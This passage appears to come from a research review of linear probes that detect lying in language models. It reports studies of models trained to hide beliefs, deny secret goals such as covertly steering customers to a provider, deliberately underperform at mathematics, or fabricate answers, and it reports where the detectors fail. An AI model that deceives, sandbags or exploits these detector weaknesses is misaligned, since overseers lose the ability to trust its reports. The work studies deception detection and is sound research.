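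Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. An untrained model has no preference for likely answers and cannot follow instructions, so a probe that tracked either one would still have a large gap over the floor. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. But von Klinski and colleagues designed it after seeing how the others failed, and it may still track something other than intent that nobody has tested for.

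### Comparisons that keep the words fixed

If a lie and an honest statement have the same wording, the wording can't reveal which one is the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B's replies about hazardous knowledge from Liars' Bench, where almost every lie is a denial. It computed the direction from the model's average activation when playing honest characters to its average when playing deceptive ones. This direction scored 0.912 on the replies, but simply checking whether each reply was a denial scored 0.916.

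On the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies), the persona direction's score fell to 0.721. The best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733 on the same replies, so the persona direction had no clear advantage. Most of its original success had come from detecting denials, whether true or false.

Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction by contrasting questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This knowledge direction did better, scoring 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so part of the signal could come from the questions.

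Another way to control for the text is to run the base model on a fine-tuned model's transcripts. For example, researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama to have information about the user's gender and deny having it. The original Llama lacks this information, but it has the same vocabulary and general knowledge and can represent tone and topic just as well, so comparing against it rules out far more explanations than comparing against a random-weight copy. If a probe separates lies from honest replies equally well on both models' activations, it is probably detecting features of the text. If it does much better on the fine-tuned model, the difference comes from something that fine-tuning added.

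In this test, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the fine-tuned Llama and 0.629 on the base model. The wording alone can't explain the difference of 0.232. However, the best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.824 on the fine-tuned model, so lies and honest replies differed along many directions, and the knowledge direction was only slightly better than the best random ones. It also failed on a fine-tuned Mistral with the same kind of secret, scoring 0.440. Fine-tuning can also change activations for reasons unrelated to lying, so even a clear difference from the base model needs further tests.

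Hollinsworth and colleagues got a stronger result, a score of 0.995, when the probe had to distinguish a lying model from an honest one giving the same denial. They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. With business customers, the probe separated false denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal.

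Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it speaks to free users. They offer a similar explanation for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, on which the probe scored 0.63. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. These explanations are plausible, but a probe could never be wrong if every failure counted as evidence that the belief was absent. Researchers need a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the probe.

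Another comparison removes knowledge from the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test that checks whether a suspect reacts differently to a true detail of a crime than to plausible decoys. The probe compares a model's activations for the possible answers to a multiple-choice question and picks the one the model seems to recognize as correct. When Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly, the probe identified the right answer with 70% to 87% accuracy on questions they knew. On questions they didn't know, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

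The probe's accuracy stayed high after fine-tuning taught a model to hide its answers, but after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, it fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the model didn't know. This suggests that the probe depends on what the model knows. However, a common unlearning method scrambles the model's representations of a topic, which could make a probe fail even if some knowledge survived. Further training can sometimes restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove.

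Dingeto also found a misleading high score. A simpler probe reached 0.985 but fell to chance in a test of whether it tracked the model's belief or its output, because it had been reading the answer the model was about to give.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A network can represent a fact that has no effect on its answer. To test for an effect, researchers remove the signal for that fact from the activations or strengthen it, then check whether the answer changes.

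Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging statements as true or false. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each one would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

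They removed several sets of features from the activations, as well as the full probe direction, and counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The full probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, given how active they were | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
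| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The full direction clearly affects the answer, which supports the claim that the model uses what the probe reads. But the features closest to the probe's direction had only a third of that effect. Removing them changed the probe's score more, but changed fewer answers, than removing the features high in both rankings. Researchers therefore can't identify what the model uses from a probe's weights alone.

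It is less clear that the experiment shows how the model lies. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Before the removal, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so its answers depended little on the statement. Removing the features may have affected a general preference for "True" more than a belief about each statement.

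A better test would reverse the truth signal under both an honest and a deceptive instruction. If a model represents "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and reversing the signal makes it represent the statement as false, it should switch to denying the statement when told to be honest and to affirming it when told to lie. If the direction only favours the word "True", reversing it would push the answer the same way under both instructions.

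A probe can be accurate even if adding its direction to a model's activations has little effect on the model's behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, one probe recovered the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma that only had instructions to deceive, the same kind of direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the true bit was 1. The direction fitted only on ally trials was much worse at detecting truth, but it moved that share between 16% and 93%.

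Dingeto got a more favourable result by adding the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B then chose that answer 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction for the answer's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction's effect did not come only from identifying an option.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports effects on Llama-3.1-70B that were larger still. Luikham took conversations in which the model had made up a false answer without being told to, and subtracted a deception direction from instructed examples. This made about 97% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions. However, the best directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception scored only 0.604, so the best place to change deception is not always the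 best place to detect it.

A causal effect also doesn't show that the signal is belief. When Al Zami and colleagues added their persona direction to Llama's activations, the model's average score for disclosing an unfavourable fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Its answers also took on the style of the deceptive characters, which might explain why it disclosed less.

### Deception without a false statement

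A probe could detect a belief that the model uses in answering and still miss an intention to deceive. Berger gives the example of Samuel Bronston. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account, when in fact he had.

Language models can select answers that are true but misleading. Berger gave three models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth, and told them to deceive without lying. After seeing two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, which is no better than choosing at random.

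The table shows how often truth probes flagged each kind of answer as false in all three models. Berger tested each probe in the same format as its training data.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
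| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger suggests that dialogue training may help probes pick up deceptiveness as well as falsity. But the models did not write the answers in this test, and the prompts did not tell them to deceive, so none of the answers reflected a model's intention. The probes may simply be flagging irrelevant answers, which would catch many of the misleading truths without detecting an aim. For example, one reply to a question about what hippos eat says that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

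Probes also flag text that is not meant to deceive. *Position* (2026), a critique of anthropomorphic claims in misalignment research, reports tests of Apollo Research's probes on honest text with features typical of deception. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and passages the model was only reciting.

Berger proposes looking for the model's representation of what a listener believes. A detector could then compare this with what the model takes to be true and look for replies that the model expects to create a false belief. Such a probe would cover statements that are true but misleading as well as lies. It would still need to distinguish effects the model intends from effects it only expects, since an honest speaker can foresee that a listener will misunderstand.

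### Models trained to hide what they believe

Testing for intent requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to give that reply automatically.

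Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that write out their reasoning before answering. Some hide a belief about the user's gender, one type invents citations in answers about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. They kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. Such reasoning comes closer to showing an aim to mislead than a label based on a prompt does.

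The beliefs also affected behaviour outside the training tasks. When a user asked one of these models to translate a sentence into French, it chose feminine endings even though the request didn't mention gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 assumed the trained gender in 78% of new situations where it was relevant.

Three detectors that had worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

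| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies, so the scores still carried some information about lying, but thresholds set on ordinary conversations no longer worked. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, Apollo Research's probe was still near chance, while the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The type of lie therefore seems to have been the problem for Apollo Research's probe, while the fine-tuning was probably the problem for the "did you lie?" probe.

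A language model that judged the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They note that verifying a model's secret belief is itself a form of lie detection, so they can only build test cases that some method already catches. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though these detectors may still be useful alongside other checks.

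Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on seven of these models, all based on Qwen 3.6. They used a larger and more varied training set and probes that combine many layers and tokens. The probes scored above 0.90 on four models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. The questions were different, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Asking each model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no", worked about as well. Over these seven models and the Bird Labs model, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

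### Deception that nobody asked for

A probe can't rely on an instruction to deceive if the model deceives without one. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on such subjects. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes had been trained on other kinds of falsehood, mostly in conversations written by other models.

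However, these answers differ in wording as well as in truth. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled them from the text, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the clearest cases on each side. A probe that recognized official phrasing could also have scored well. The base model can't serve as a control here, because no version of these models exists without the political training. A model with the same language ability but different political training might provide a comparison.

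In another test, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the answer was the same each time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes kept its original answer, so they could compare both responses to the same prompt. Within the Qwen family, their best probe was nearly perfect from Qwen3.5-9B upwards. This is good evidence that the probe tracks a conflict between the answer and the model's earlier belief. It is weaker evidence that the probe tracks an intention to deceive, because the model may have followed the hint to get the answer right, or even changed its belief when it saw the hint.

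Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on these conversations, and one trained on other uninstructed examples scored 0.981. Some of what probes learn from instructed deception therefore carries over to uninstructed deception. But classifiers trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for those trained on uninstructed examples. The result for omissions also shows that a probe can detect deception that involves no false statement if its training data include examples of it.

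In these conversations, the system prompt contained the true fact and a judge model labelled each reply by its content. A careful reader could therefore identify the deception from the transcript, and the probe may have relied on the same text. A plan to deceive might be present before the reply begins, so the score at the last token of the prompt is relevant to intent. That score was only 0.604, which gives little sign of such a plan, although the model could also form one while writing or represent it in a way that a linear probe misses.

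### What a probe would have to show

No published probe appears to have passed tests for all four steps on the same model and data. The table lists the evidence needed for each step.

| Claim | What the probe would have to show |
|---|---|
| Training produced the signal | A score above the floor on many random-weight copies, by a margin that researchers chose in advance |
| The signal is the model's belief | Correct rankings when the true answer differs from the prescribed, likely and compliant ones; a clear drop when the base model processes the same text or when the model lacks the knowledge |
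| The model uses the belief | A change in the answer when researchers reverse the signal, in opposite directions for honest and lying models, and little effect from random directions of the same size |
| The model aims to deceive | Detection of misleading truths as well as lies, without false alarms on honest mistakes, fiction or sarcasm; a change in the signal when the same statement could no longer mislead the listener |
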